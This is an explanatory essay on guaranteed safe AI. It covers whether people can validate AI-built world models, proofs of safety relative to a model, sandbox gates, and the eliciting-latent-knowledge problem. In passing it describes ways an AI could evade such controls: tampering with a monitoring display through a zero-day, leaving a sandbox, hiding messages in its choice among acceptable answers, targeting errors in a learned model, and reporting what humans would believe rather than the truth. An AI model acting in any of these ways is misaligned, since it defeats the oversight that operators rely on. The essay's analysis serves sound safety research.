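# Whether validating an AI-built world model is itself judging outputs humans cannot assess

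## World models, certificates and the question of who checks them

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for getting useful work out of powerful AI systems without having to trust them. The system can propose any action, but the action is carried out only after a program has checked a mathematical proof that it is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, named the family and set out its common design. A proof can only be about a mathematical model of the world, and they expect AI to produce much of that model where the world gets complicated. Critics argue that if the AI is superhuman, people who could not judge its actions have no better chance of judging its model.

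### The three parts

A power grid is a convenient example, and one that advocates use. When the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched its Safeguarded AI programme, it named grid balancing as a possible application (ARIA, 2024). Suppose an operator hands a regional grid to an AI system. Every few seconds the system proposes new settings, such as how much each generator should produce and which batteries should charge.

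The world model is a mathematical description of what would happen if a proposal went through. For a power grid, it consists of equations for the generators, lines, loads and automatic controls, which can be used to compute the resulting frequency, voltages and power flows. The safety specification formally states, in the model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable. It might require that the frequency stay close to 60 hertz and that no line carry more than its thermal limit. The verifier is a program that checks a proof that the proposal meets the specification relative to the model. People also use "world model" loosely for any learned simulator of physical scenes. A certifying world model has a much more demanding role, because it has to support a safety proof before the system may act.

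Dalrymple and colleagues note that without a world model, a proof can only relate the system's inputs to its outputs. It could establish that the controller never orders a generator above its rated power, but not that the lights stay on.

Engineers have already built parts of this design for grids. In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026), a neural network trained on simulated operating records proposes generator settings, and a physics-based check screens them. On a 140-node test grid, the controller cut accumulated control error by more than 99% compared with tuned conventional control. The check covers dips in frequency and overheating lines but not slow oscillations between regions or voltage collapse, so a setting that passes could still cause either. Stricter guarantees exist for small systems. Reachability analysis computes a region that contains every trajectory the equations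 permit, and *Power System CBFs* (2026) cites earlier work that used it to verify a standard 30-node grid for stability and voltage limits.

The verifier requires the least trust. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical, and Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of a checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code. People then have to understand only that code, not the AI or the proof. Mechanical checking does not reduce what people must understand about the specification and the world model. Along with the checker, these belong to the trusted base, the parts of the safety argument that no proof checks and that people must accept on other grounds.

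### Why the proof holds only relative to the model

On 10 August 1996 a high-voltage line in the American Pacific Northwest sagged close to a tree and shorted out. More lines failed about five minutes later, generators at the McNary dam began to trip, and power started to swing between regions. The swings grew until the western grid broke into four islands and 7.49 million customers lost electricity.

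In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) replayed the outage on the region's standard computer model. In the simulation the grid recovers: the swings die away, the voltage does not sag, and the frequency dips by only 60% of the recorded amount. A proof that the grid would recover could have been flawless relative to that model. The proof would have passed verification, which checks a claim inside the model, but the model would have failed validation, which establishes that it matches the world well enough for its use.

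The three engineers then repaired the model. Among other changes, they added the automatic controls that had raised output at several dams, replaced an oversimplified model of a long direct-current line, and represented air conditioners and irrigation pumps as motors. The simulated grid then also broke up, oscillating at 0.208 hertz just beforehand, compared with a recorded 0.217 hertz. This is partly encouraging for validation, because experts could find the errors and understood every correction. But they had recordings of the disaster, and a model used for certification has to be right before a disaster happens.

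Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, described an American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a large missile attack in 1960 when the moon rose and reflected its radar signals. The designers had not allowed for the moon. Smith argued that a correctness proof would not have helped, because it ties a program to a model, and there was no theory of how models relate to the world. Even machines built to fit a model can depart from it. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of the "rowhammer" attack, in which rapid changes to two rows of computer memory can alter the row between them. According to a proof that assumes idealised transistors, this would be impossible.

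Defenders of formal proof mostly grant this. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, agrees that a theorem about the real world is a theorem about a model of it, and that reality can differ from any model in unexpected ways. He says verification was never meant to replace testing. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof covering all its functions, still test it, partly to confirm that its interface is what they intended. Paulson adds that the evidence suggests bugs do not turn up in the verified code. That record is impressive, but a kernel operates in a far simpler environment than a grid does.

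### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building a world model in levels, by how much safety each would give if it worked. They spell out the human role only for Levels 2 and 3, but for the other levels it follows from the level's definition.

| Level | World model | What people have to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world lie implicit in the training data and the system's design | The system's own behaviour, by testing |
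| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions against measurements, since nobody can read its workings |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models | Whether it gives enough credence to particular models that people wrote |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly produced with machine learning | The whole model, through a full audit by domain experts |
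| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physics | The physical laws, where they apply, and the data about starting conditions |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The specification |

In the grid example, a Level 1 model might be a neural network trained on years of grid recordings. Operators can compare its forecasts with what happens, but they cannot tell by reading the network what it will predict in situations missing from the recordings. At Level 2, they could check whether the generator of models assigns substantial probability to the textbook equations for a spinning turbine. Passing this check would show that the system has kept what engineers already know. It would provide much less evidence about where the system goes beyond the textbook, which is where its help is worth having.

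The critics' objection applies most directly to Level 3, because the definition assumes that experts can audit everything. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as a readable program, and they place the result at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4 depending on how far people audit it. However good an AI-written model is, it therefore reaches Level 3 only if people succeed in auditing it.

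Level 4 replaces much of that reading with proof. Roughly, a model is a sound abstraction if its predictions include, in the model's own terms, every state that physics allows the real system to reach. Proving this would take immense computing power, and physics alone would not be enough. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law. The equivalent fact in 1996 was how many air conditioners were running.

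Level 5 covers only a narrow set of claims about the grid system. A claim at this level must hold in all possible worlds, so it cannot depend on how this particular grid behaves. That leaves claims about the controller's own outputs, such as the limit on generator orders. One system can mix levels, using a very strong one for its sensors and a weaker one for the people it deals with.

### An error rate that someone has to establish

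A world model does not have to be perfect for a proof to be worth something. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. Suppose a proof shows that a policy is safe for n steps relative to the model, and suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the policy stays safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The chance that the model holds at the first step is at least 1 − ε. If it has held so far, the chance that it holds at the next step is also at least 1 − ε. The chance that it holds for n steps is therefore at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the proof applies as long as the model holds.

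With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the bound is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the grid controller acts every four seconds, 1,000 steps take a little over an hour. The figure is a lower bound because some model errors cause no harm. It also assumes that ε limits the chance of error at each step regardless of what has happened so far. If ε limits only the overall error rate at each step, the guaranteed bound is 1 − nε, which is zero in this example.

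Someone must first establish ε, which the bound does not provide. To promise 99% safety for a year of four-second steps, ε would have to be around one in 800 million. Testing could support such a number in principle. By a standard rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below ε takes about 3/ε trials without an error, or roughly 300 years of continuous operation here. The trials would also have to resemble the future. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, so one should assume that conditions will shift. Power grids already fail in new ways without AI. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination* (2026) reports that the experts who investigated the April 2025 blackout of the Iberian Peninsula found it was the first ever caused by overvoltage.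 Anyone estimating an error rate from earlier blackouts would have had no such case to include.

Shortening the horizon to ten steps raises the figure to 99% for the same ε. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends short-horizon guarantees together with a monitor that compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious backup controller when they diverge. The monitor is essential because a hundred ten-step guarantees in a row multiply out to the same 37% unless something between them catches the model's errors in time. In 1996 a monitor would have had a little over a minute between the first swings and the break-up.

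### The argument in premises

The difficulty of judging an AI's model is related to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where they outperform their supervisors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) traces the term to Dario Amodei and colleagues, who asked in 2016 how to make good use of limited human oversight in training. By 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had defined it in terms of systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand." Critics argue that guaranteed safe AI does not avoid this problem, even though it replaces the human verdict on each action with a proof.

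1. To certify a superhuman system's actions, a world model must be rich enough to foresee their effects.
2. A model that rich is itself a superhuman product.
3. People cannot reliably assess superhuman products.
4. Therefore people cannot validate the model.

If the argument is sound, relying on an AI-built world model moves the problem from the outputs to the model, which people cannot assess either.

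The framework's own definition supports premise 1, because it requires the model to cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, a single-author draft, argues that this must include the human social world, even for a grid controller, if it sends price signals to households and factories. A critic in the online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* connects premises 1 and 2 with an example from software. The model must distinguish harmless programs from ones that exploit unknown flaws, or else block all code. The critic says that telling them apart "probably requires nearly as much intelligence as our AI has." Dalrymple and colleagues similarly concede that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence.

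Premise 3 is too strong as it stands, because a short program can assess a proof even when the proof is a superhuman product. The critics need the narrower claim that a world model is not like a proof, because no easy mechanical test shows that it fits the world. The premise can look true because, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) observes, humans by definition struggle to evaluate performance on tasks that need scalable oversight. Quantity can also make output hard to evaluate. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before it passes expert understanding, and a world model of a whole grid could be very long without containing one difficult line.

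Each proposed escape denies one of these premises.

**A narrower model** is one ground for rejecting premise 1. The argument is that the model need not foresee everything if it is a sound overapproximation, which allows for everything that can really happen and perhaps more. Dalrymple and colleagues would handle human behaviour with nondeterminism. The model leaves open which of several behaviours occurs, without assigning probabilities, and the proof has to cover them all. Ammann limits the approach to domains with solid science behind them, which include electrical grids but not chatbots. A related reply to premise 2 is that a model can be much simpler than the system it certifies, as the rules of chess are simpler than a good chess player. Whether the same holds for grids or economies is, as Dalrymple and colleagues say, an empirical question.

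**Empirical testing** is one ground for rejecting premise 3. People can score a forecast without understanding how it was produced, and they can do so on harmless cases before the system acts. But guaranteed safe AI is motivated by the concern that tests cannot rule out rare failures or the possibility that a system behaves differently when tested. Its advocates have to explain why tests would work better for a world model than for the system the model is supposed to certify.

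**Review by parts** is another way to deny premise 3, on the ground that nobody has to assess the whole model. One team checks the turbines, another the lines, and a third the loads. The 1996 model is a discouraging precedent, since planners assembled it from data that individual utilities supplied, and it left out the automatic controls that put further stress on the system. But it isn't a clean test of the method, because some of the parts were also wrong, and there is no sign that anyone had reviewed them as carefully as a safety certificate would require.

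**Scientific-style validation** is another way to deny premise 3. Physicists trust theories that most of them could never have invented, because those theories are compact and have survived a great deal of data. Worden explains why compactness matters with the example of a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous unexplained table. If it passes 120 tests, we know only that it works for those 120 cases. If a simple theory explains how a multiplier works, a modest set of tests can justify trusting it for all numbers. By that standard, a black-box simulator of the grid could never qualify, however many forecasts it got right, and an AI-written causal model would qualify only to the extent that it stayed simple enough for people to reason with.

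## The argument over whether a certifying model must be as capable as the system it certifies

The reply to premise 2, that a certifying model can be much simpler than the system it certifies, faces a hard test in software. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before a program's makers know about it. A system that writes better code than any person will probably find zero-days that no person has found. For people to prove that its code is harmless, the certifying model would apparently already have to cover those flaws, which would make it about as good as the system at finding them.

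### Does the model need to contain every unknown flaw?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, raised the problem in 2023 while discussing an earlier plan by David Dalrymple. In his deliberately modest example, a user wants a screen that shows which Python program is running on a machine, and an AI system could exploit a zero-day to tamper with that screen. Roger asked whether the model would have to include all possible zero-days. He also asked whether a computer would cost about as much as an ordinary one if people instead had to formally verify all its hardware and software. As a possible solution, he suggested that a crude model could return "maybe a zero-day" whenever an action went beyond what it explicitly covers.

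Another participant answered that the plan was closer to this last idea. During training, the system loses reward whenever it tries an action that the model cannot confidently rule out as an exploit, so it learns to propose simpler actions that are easier to verify. The proof then covers the action rather than the whole computer. An operating system may be full of unknown flaws, but a program that only adds up a column of numbers and makes no requests to the operating system is very unlikely to trigger them. Roger agreed that guarantees about actions looked easier to get than guarantees about a whole codebase, but he still expected nothing that could compete with ordinary software any time soon.

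Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, took the objection further in the comments on Dalrymple and colleagues' 2024 paper. He thought caution would not help much, because most of the work is in building a model that predicts the world well at all. A model too weak to tell exploits from safe code would have to block all code.

### The exchange between Greenblatt and Skalse

Joar Skalse, one of the paper's two lead authors, replied that the model does not have to predict as well as the AI. It has to predict only the variables that matter for the safety specification, and only for the range of outputs the AI may produce.

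Greenblatt asked whether predicting those variables would "contain all of the difficulty of predicting the world", since anything can affect them. For example, a grid specification might mention only whether hospitals keep their power. That is one yes-or-no variable per hospital, but it can depend on a storm, a strike at a gas terminal or a rumour that makes everyone charge their cars at once. Greenblatt compared the proposal to building a language model that only has to predict the lower-case version of scientific papers. He considered that task just as hard as predicting all text, even though it sounds narrower.

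Skalse answered that how capable the certifying model must be depends on the specification, and he pointed to existing kinds of proof. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling everything about the earth's climate. Cryptographers can prove a protocol unbreakable, under certain assumptions, without modelling the people who use it. Programmers can prove that a program will finish within a fixed amount of time and memory, whatever its input. He expected that some properties of AI systems could be proved in a similar way, such as never copying themselves to an external computer or never tampering with a particular sensor.

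The bridge proof is conditional on an earthquake strength that seismologists have to estimate. The cryptographic proof is more interesting for AI safety because it covers opponents cleverer than its author. A typical proof shows that any attacker with limited computing power who breaks the protocol could also solve a mathematical problem widely believed to be intractable, so nobody has to foresee the attack. The proof fails if the problem turns out to be easy, or if an attacker exploits something the model leaves out, such as how much power a chip draws.

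Greenblatt granted that checks like these can improve safety. He asked whether there are interesting cases that conventional tools cannot verify but a purpose-built world model can. He doubted that a fully readable model as smart as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would be useful for anything. If he is right, a useful world model would have to be smarter than GPT-3 or have a very different mix of abilities.

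Skalse took the second option. He wrote that GPT-3's abilities were wide but shallow, while safety proofs mostly need abilities that are "narrow but deep." His example was a detailed computational model of the human body, which might make it possible to prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. He acknowledged that no such model existed but thought people could plausibly build one with AI tools before too long. They could then use it to certify the products of a drug-design system that draws on a lot of information the model leaves out.

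This example answers Greenblatt's question, but its support is much weaker than the bridge's, because people designed bridges, protocols and programming languages partly so that they could reason about them, and nobody designed the body that way. It is also hard to say in advance how narrow the model can be. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed in the late 1950s, seemed remarkably safe for the adults who took it, but it caused severe limb defects in children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. The drug would have passed a test against a very deep model of one adult body. To know that the model must include the foetus, someone must already know where the drug can cause harm, and the reply does not answer this part of Greenblatt's objection.

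Skalse also worked through a case in which the model is plainly simpler than the system. Suppose people want to be sure that a chess program cannot lose within a certain number of moves. If they hire strong players to attack it and retrain it on every loss, they get only a weak guarantee, because the players may have missed some strategies. They could instead train a network to predict what the rules of chess allow, estimate statistically how often the network is wrong, and prove that the program cannot lose relative to that model. The model does not include the opponent. The proof covers every legal reply, so it would hold against a player far stronger than anyone alive.

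He cautioned that the chess program might target the errors in the learned model. An error rate of one position in a million is an average over positions, and a program that finds the bad positions can reach them much more often than that. Chess is also a favourable case because its rules define losing. Policies are not always more complicated than their environments, since a thermostat, for example, is far simpler than the flow of heat through a house.

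### How sound overapproximation works

The cryptographic and chess proofs do without a model of the opponent because they allow for anything the opponent might do. Sound overapproximation applies the same idea to the whole world model. Dalrymple and colleagues define the condition by comparing two procedures, which are easiest to follow on the grid:

1. Let the real grid run for four seconds, then describe the result in the model's terms.
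2. Describe the present grid in the model's terms, then run the model for four seconds.

The model is a sound abstraction if translating a real state and then running the model allows every result that could come from letting the world change and then translating. In the paper's notation this is f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g, read from left to right, where f is how the world really changes, g is how the model changes and a is the translation from real states to the model's states. If the condition holds for one step, it holds for any number of steps, so every real course of events has a counterpart in the model. If the translation marks every real danger as unsafe, and no course of events in the model ends in an unsafe state, then no real course of events ends in danger.

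Suppose the model records electricity demand only in bands of 100 megawatts, and real demand can change by at most 30 megawatts in four seconds. Demand is now 1,040 megawatts, so the model places it in the band from 1,000 to 1,100. Four seconds later, real demand will be between 1,010 and 1,070. But because the model records only the band, it must allow for any starting point within it, and so for any demand from 970 to 1,130, a range that touches three bands. A proposal passes if it is safe for all demands between 900 and 1,200 megawatts.

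The imprecision then grows, because the model has to add another band on either side with each further step. After ten steps real demand can have moved by at most 300 megawatts, but the model allows anything from 0 to 2,100. The model is still sound but almost useless, because hardly any setting is safe across that whole range. Finer bands would help but make the model larger.

The proof is sound only if the 30-megawatt figure is correct. If a steelworks can disconnect 200 megawatts at once, the model is wrong and the proof guarantees nothing about the grid. The figure is part of the trusted base, but it is much easier to validate than a forecast. Engineers can check it against records and a list of the largest machines on the grid, without having to predict when the steelworks will switch off. The main risk is that nobody thinks to include the steelworks in that check.

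The same approach works with probabilities. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, a world model may return a set of probability distributions over what happens next, rather than just one. If a proof shows that the chance of harm is at most 1% under every distribution in the set, then the real chance is at most 1%, provided the set contains the true distribution. Adding distributions makes the set more likely to contain the true one, but it also makes the proof harder. If the set contains every distribution, it must contain the true one, but the best provable bound on the chance of harm is then 100%. In the discussion under *A list of core AI safety problems*, one participant made a similar point about models with infinitely many states, saying that a probabilistic bound can be guaranteed sound but might still not be tight enough to justify confidence.

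### Screening viruses by cell entry

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, has given an example of how much a conservative model can leave out. A critic had argued that nobody can predict how dangerous a virus is without simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. Ammann replied that only precise predictions, such as how many times an infected person will cough, would require this, and that showing a virus cannot enter human cells is enough to guarantee that it will not infect people. The model would pair each protein that the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and simulate a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres to see whether the virus can enter. If no pair permits entry, the virus passes. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

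A virus with ten proteins and roughly 3,000 kinds of human surface protein give about 30,000 pairs. Modeling them all is a large calculation, but far less than modeling a whole body. The main assumption is that a virus must enter cells to infect someone and that entry shows up in at least one pair, which is short enough for virologists to debate.

HIV normally needs two different surface proteins, one after the other, to enter a cell, so a test of single pairs could miss its route. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a model that represented the proteins without their sugars would miss them. Virologists know both facts and could correct the model. They could less easily correct it for a route that no known virus uses, and a superhuman designer might find one.

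The simulation also requires a lot of computation. In the 2023 discussion of Dalrymple's plan, a commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry wrote that even estimating quantum effects on the motion of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre wide took days on hundreds of processor cores. Ammann's patch, taken to a depth of 10 nanometres, contains about 300,000 such cubes. Anyone running the screen would need a coarser simulation, and the overapproximation would remain sound only if that simulation's predictions had a proven error bound. Ammann acknowledged that the full scheme was beyond current capabilities, but expected AI progress to bring it closer.

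Steve Omohundro, another co-author, has proposed a gate for DNA synthesis machines. A biosafety board lists the permitted sequences, and the machine provably makes nothing else. The certifying model has to describe only the machine and the list, not any biology. The gate would stop a rogue AI from printing a new pathogen, however clever the design. It would also stop a benign AI from printing a new medicine until the board had assessed it, so people would again have to judge the AI's output.

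Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, rejected the whole line of reply. He called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound overapproximations are feasible. An overapproximation is vacuous if it is so permissive that nothing useful passes. He also complained that advocates discuss feasibility in closed, well-understood domains and leave out natural language, but argue that the work is important because current or near-future AI, which does much of its work in natural language, needs rigorous guarantees. Another commenter asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

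The complaint about scope is fair, since Ammann already excludes chatbots and nobody in the exchange offered an overapproximation of psychology that would let a persuasive system say anything useful. But the blanket claim of infeasibility is too strong. The demand model above is sound and useful for one step if its assumption holds, and ordinary software verification routinely uses abstractions of this kind. The disagreement is over how far they extend beyond engineered systems.

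### A gate for 10,000 programs

There are options between the two Greenblatt offers, which are distinguishing exploits from safe code and running no code. Suppose an AI system might submit any of 10,000 programs, 100 of them harmful, to a gate that cannot check them one at a time. The gate's model sorts the programs into classes, and the gate lets a program through only if there is a proof that its whole class is harmless. To be sound, the gate must block every class that contains a harmful program.

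| Model | Classes containing harmful programs | Programs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 classes of 1,000 | all 10 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 classes of 10 | between 10 and 100 | between 100 and 1,000 |
| 10,000 classes of 1 | 100 | 100 |

With ten coarse classes, each containing a harmful program, nothing runs, which is the outcome Greenblatt described. With 1,000 classes, in the worst case each harmful program is in a different class, alongside nine harmless ones. The gate then blocks 1,000 programs and lets 9,000 through. The model still cannot distinguish the harmful program in a blocked class from the nine harmless ones, but soundness does not require it to.

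The saving also depends on the verifier being able to prove the other 900 classes harmless. For that, the classes have to be based on features that bear on harm, such as which files a program can change. Sorting the programs alphabetically would also produce 1,000 classes, but the verifier couldn't prove a program harmless from its name. Finding good features requires some of the knowledge that the model was supposed not to need.

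The other condition is that the programs people want are among the 9,000. Suppose only 50 of the 10,000 do the job the user needs, and all 50 use the network in ways that the model cannot prove safe. The gate would then let through 90% of all programs but none of the useful ones. This is a particularly serious worry for a superhuman system, because people would want it mainly for programs unlike any that people have written and analysed before.

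Dalrymple, who posts online as davidad, considers an AI system that "does nothing" the most likely failure mode (*All of davidad's Comments + Replies*). A gate that fails this way, by blocking too much, is safer than one that wrongly lets things through, but its owners will be under pressure to loosen it.

The specification could instead require the gate to prove only that a program cannot leave its sandbox, rather than that the program is harmless. A sandbox is a closed compartment in which a program can compute without access to the rest of the machine. If a program can affect the outside only by returning a result of fixed length, the model needs the processor's instructions, the boundaries of the memory and the rule for returning a result. It can treat the program nondeterministically, as any sequence of instructions. One proof about the sandbox then covers all 10,000 programs, including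 the 100 harmful ones, and all of them may run.

The model has become smaller and the gate more permissive because the property is easier to verify. Zero-days in the rest of the machine's software no longer matter if no program can reach them. A zero-day in the sandbox would still matter, but the sandbox is a single fixed piece of software that can be small and that people can verify once. The hardware must also behave as the model assumes.

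The result itself remains a risk, because a program that never left the sandbox can still do harm through an operator who reads its result and acts on it. Ammann describes a partial remedy, which is to require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then either give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 answers were equally acceptable, it could convey ten bits by choosing among them, which might be enough for part of a hidden message. A weaker version of the remedy allows more than one bit but still sets a limit. This bounds a superhuman system's influence without any model of the people it might influence, but it suits problems with a single right answer, such as finding the smallest number with a certain property, much better than problems with many acceptable answers, such as designing a drug or writing a program.

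### Two theorems about models and control

Two theorems can seem to settle the dispute in the critics' favour. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the older one in 1970 in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If a certifying gate is a regulator, the theorem apparently requires it to model the AI and everything the AI can affect.

The theorem is much weaker than its title. In Conant and Ashby's setting, a regulator responds to a system's state with an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by the outcome's entropy. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. So the best regulator produces a single outcome in each state.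 If several actions lead to that outcome, the simplest such regulator always picks the same one, so its action is a function of the system's state.

In the theorem, "model" means only that function. A thermostat that switches on below 19 degrees and off above it has such a model, though it predicts nothing. The function can even be constant. If a gate blocks every proposal, nothing ever happens, so the outcome is perfectly predictable and the gate is an ideal regulator in Conant and Ashby's sense. The theorem therefore sets no minimum on what a certifier must represent. It also does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, because a bad outcome that is certain to occur also has zero entropy.

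The more recent result is a better candidate. Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2025 that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe them fully, and that its success rate on every goal in the range is within a fixed factor of the best possible. They show how to recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

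The method is to offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose a switch works with some unknown probability. The agent must choose between two goals over 100 attempts: that the switch works at most k times, or that it works more than k times. The agent's first move shows which goal it has chosen. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal, so its choice will change at some point as k rises. If it changes at about k = 70, the agent's behaviour contains an estimate that the switch works about 70% of the time, whether or not anyone built a model into it. Longer goals and better agents give more accurate estimates. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain such a model.

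This theorem is about the system that needs certifying. It supports an argument by Dalrymple and colleagues, who respond to the worry that the world is too complex to model. They point out that the most alarming scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and they reason that if an AI can do that, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. Richens and colleagues' result suggests that, under their assumptions, such a model would already exist inside the AI. But that model would be as capable as the system, because it would be part of it, and people would have to extract it before they could use it. Critics say people cannot validate this kind of model.

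The theorem does not cover a certifier, because a certifier pursues no goals in the environment. The same reasoning would extend to a certifier that had to give the exact probability of every multi-step outcome, since anyone could recover the transition probabilities from its answers. A gate that checks one fixed property and may block whatever it cannot prove safe reveals far less. A gate that blocks everything is sound in every environment without containing information about any of them. So neither theorem shows that a sound certifier must match the system. The demand that the certifier also let useful things through is what raises the required capability.

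### Which properties need a capable model

The cases can be ordered by how much a model has to cover before a gate becomes useful as well as sound.

| Safety property | What the model must cover | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A program finishes within set time and memory | The language and the machine | The purpose of the program, its users |
| A program cannot leave its sandbox | The sandbox's boundary and the hardware | Zero-days in all other software |
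| A machine makes only listed DNA sequences | The machine and the list | All of biology |
| A new virus cannot enter human cells | How viral and cell-surface molecules interact | The rest of the body |
| A new drug is harmless | Human bodies in all their variety, including pregnancy | Most of the world outside the body |
| New code with network access is harmless | Other people's software, unknown flaws, the code's users | Very little |
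| Advice does not manipulate its reader | Human psychology | Very little |

In the first three rows, the specification describes a boundary that people built, and the proof shows that nothing crosses it. The system's capability hardly matters there, provided that it cannot get around the hardware assumptions. Greenblatt is right about the last two rows, because harm can reach people by so many routes that a crude model would have to block nearly everything. A model good enough to let the useful cases through would have to represent software or people about as well as the system does.

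A highly capable model would also be harder to verify. Greenblatt pointed out that the harder a model is to run, the harder it is to prove anything about what it predicts, and he was very sceptical of proofs about detailed simulations. Skalse agreed that this would be hard but thought it might still be feasible, since people already verify software in complex settings and AI could do much of the work.

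The dispute remains open for the rows on viruses and drugs. Skalse's narrow but deep models would be most valuable there, and they could exceed human ability within their field while covering nothing about the rest of the world. Such a model would not have to match the system it certifies, but premise 3 would still apply because people would have to validate a superhuman account of human biology.

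Some tasks can move up the table if people restrict what the system may do. Dalrymple gave the example of robots that install solar panels without damaging animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talk to people only through a highly structured script. Engineers can review every sentence in the script, so the model can leave out most of human psychology, but it still has to cover animals and roofs. Dalrymple thought people could probably specify such tasks without paralysing the system, but he conceded that completing them would not end the period of acute risk from AI.

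## The argument that correct predictions do not reveal what a model knows

Nobody could follow every step of a superhuman model of human biology, but people could test its predictions. The model could correctly forecast every blood test and scan for a year, which would seem a good reason to trust it, and still leave people unable to find out from it whether a drug is hurting the patient. This is because a safety specification is about harm, and instruments record only some signs of it.

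Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. A latent variable is a quantity inside a model that represents a state of the world nobody directly observes. Here, a model "knows" something if its internal calculations contain and use the information, even if its output never shows it.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, introduced the problem with a thought experiment. An AI system runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate well, so the system chooses its own actions:

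1. A learned predictor takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People rate how good the predicted video looks, or a model that imitates their ratings does so.
3. The system searches over many sequences and carries out one with a high rating.

Some sequences of actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a glass copy, or put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look perfect, and the prediction would be correct because the camera would record what looks like the diamond, so comparing the prediction with later footage would never reveal an error. The search makes such tricks more likely because it selects whatever earns a high rating.

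Extra cameras help only until the search finds a sequence of actions that produces a false image on all of them. The predictor probably already contains the missing information, because it has to represent a thief's tampering somewhere in its calculations to predict what the camera will show afterward. Christiano and colleagues want people to be able to ask whether the diamond is still there and get an answer that draws on those calculations.

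### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious approach is to train a reporter, an added part of the network that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions about them. People would train it on cases they understand, such as clumsy robberies, and hope it still answers correctly in cases they don't understand.

This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator finds the part of the calculation that represents the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that conclusion. Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

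| What happens | What people believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it past the camera | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect copy, unseen | It is there | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, and people cannot use that row for training or testing because they would label it wrongly. Both reporters get full marks on every case people can label correctly, so adding more of these cases would not distinguish them.

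The human simulator and the direct translator match correct labels equally well, but labelling mistakes would lead training to favour the human simulator, which is the wrong one. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and get 50 wrong, always because a mirror hid the thief. The human simulator makes the same mistakes and matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,950.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned both observations into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable. If the evaluators are always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, training may produce a system that simulates the evaluators, provided the training method does not distinguish between systems that perform optimally in training. If the evaluators also make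 mistakes during training, and the system can learn to predict those mistakes, every optimal system simulates the evaluators.

The theorem about perfect labels shows only that training may go wrong, not how likely that is. It also does not rule out methods that select among optimal systems based on how they work inside. Ordinary training already favors some systems in this way, since it tends to find simple solutions first, so it matters which reporter is simpler.

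At first sight, the direct translator seems simpler than the human simulator, because it needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the dictionary can grow without any obvious limit as the predictor's concepts become less like ours. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, even counting the people in a room takes a complicated translation, while simulating a person is no more complex than before. A preference for simplicity could therefore select the honest direct translator for modest predictors but wrongly select the human simulator for the most advanced ones.

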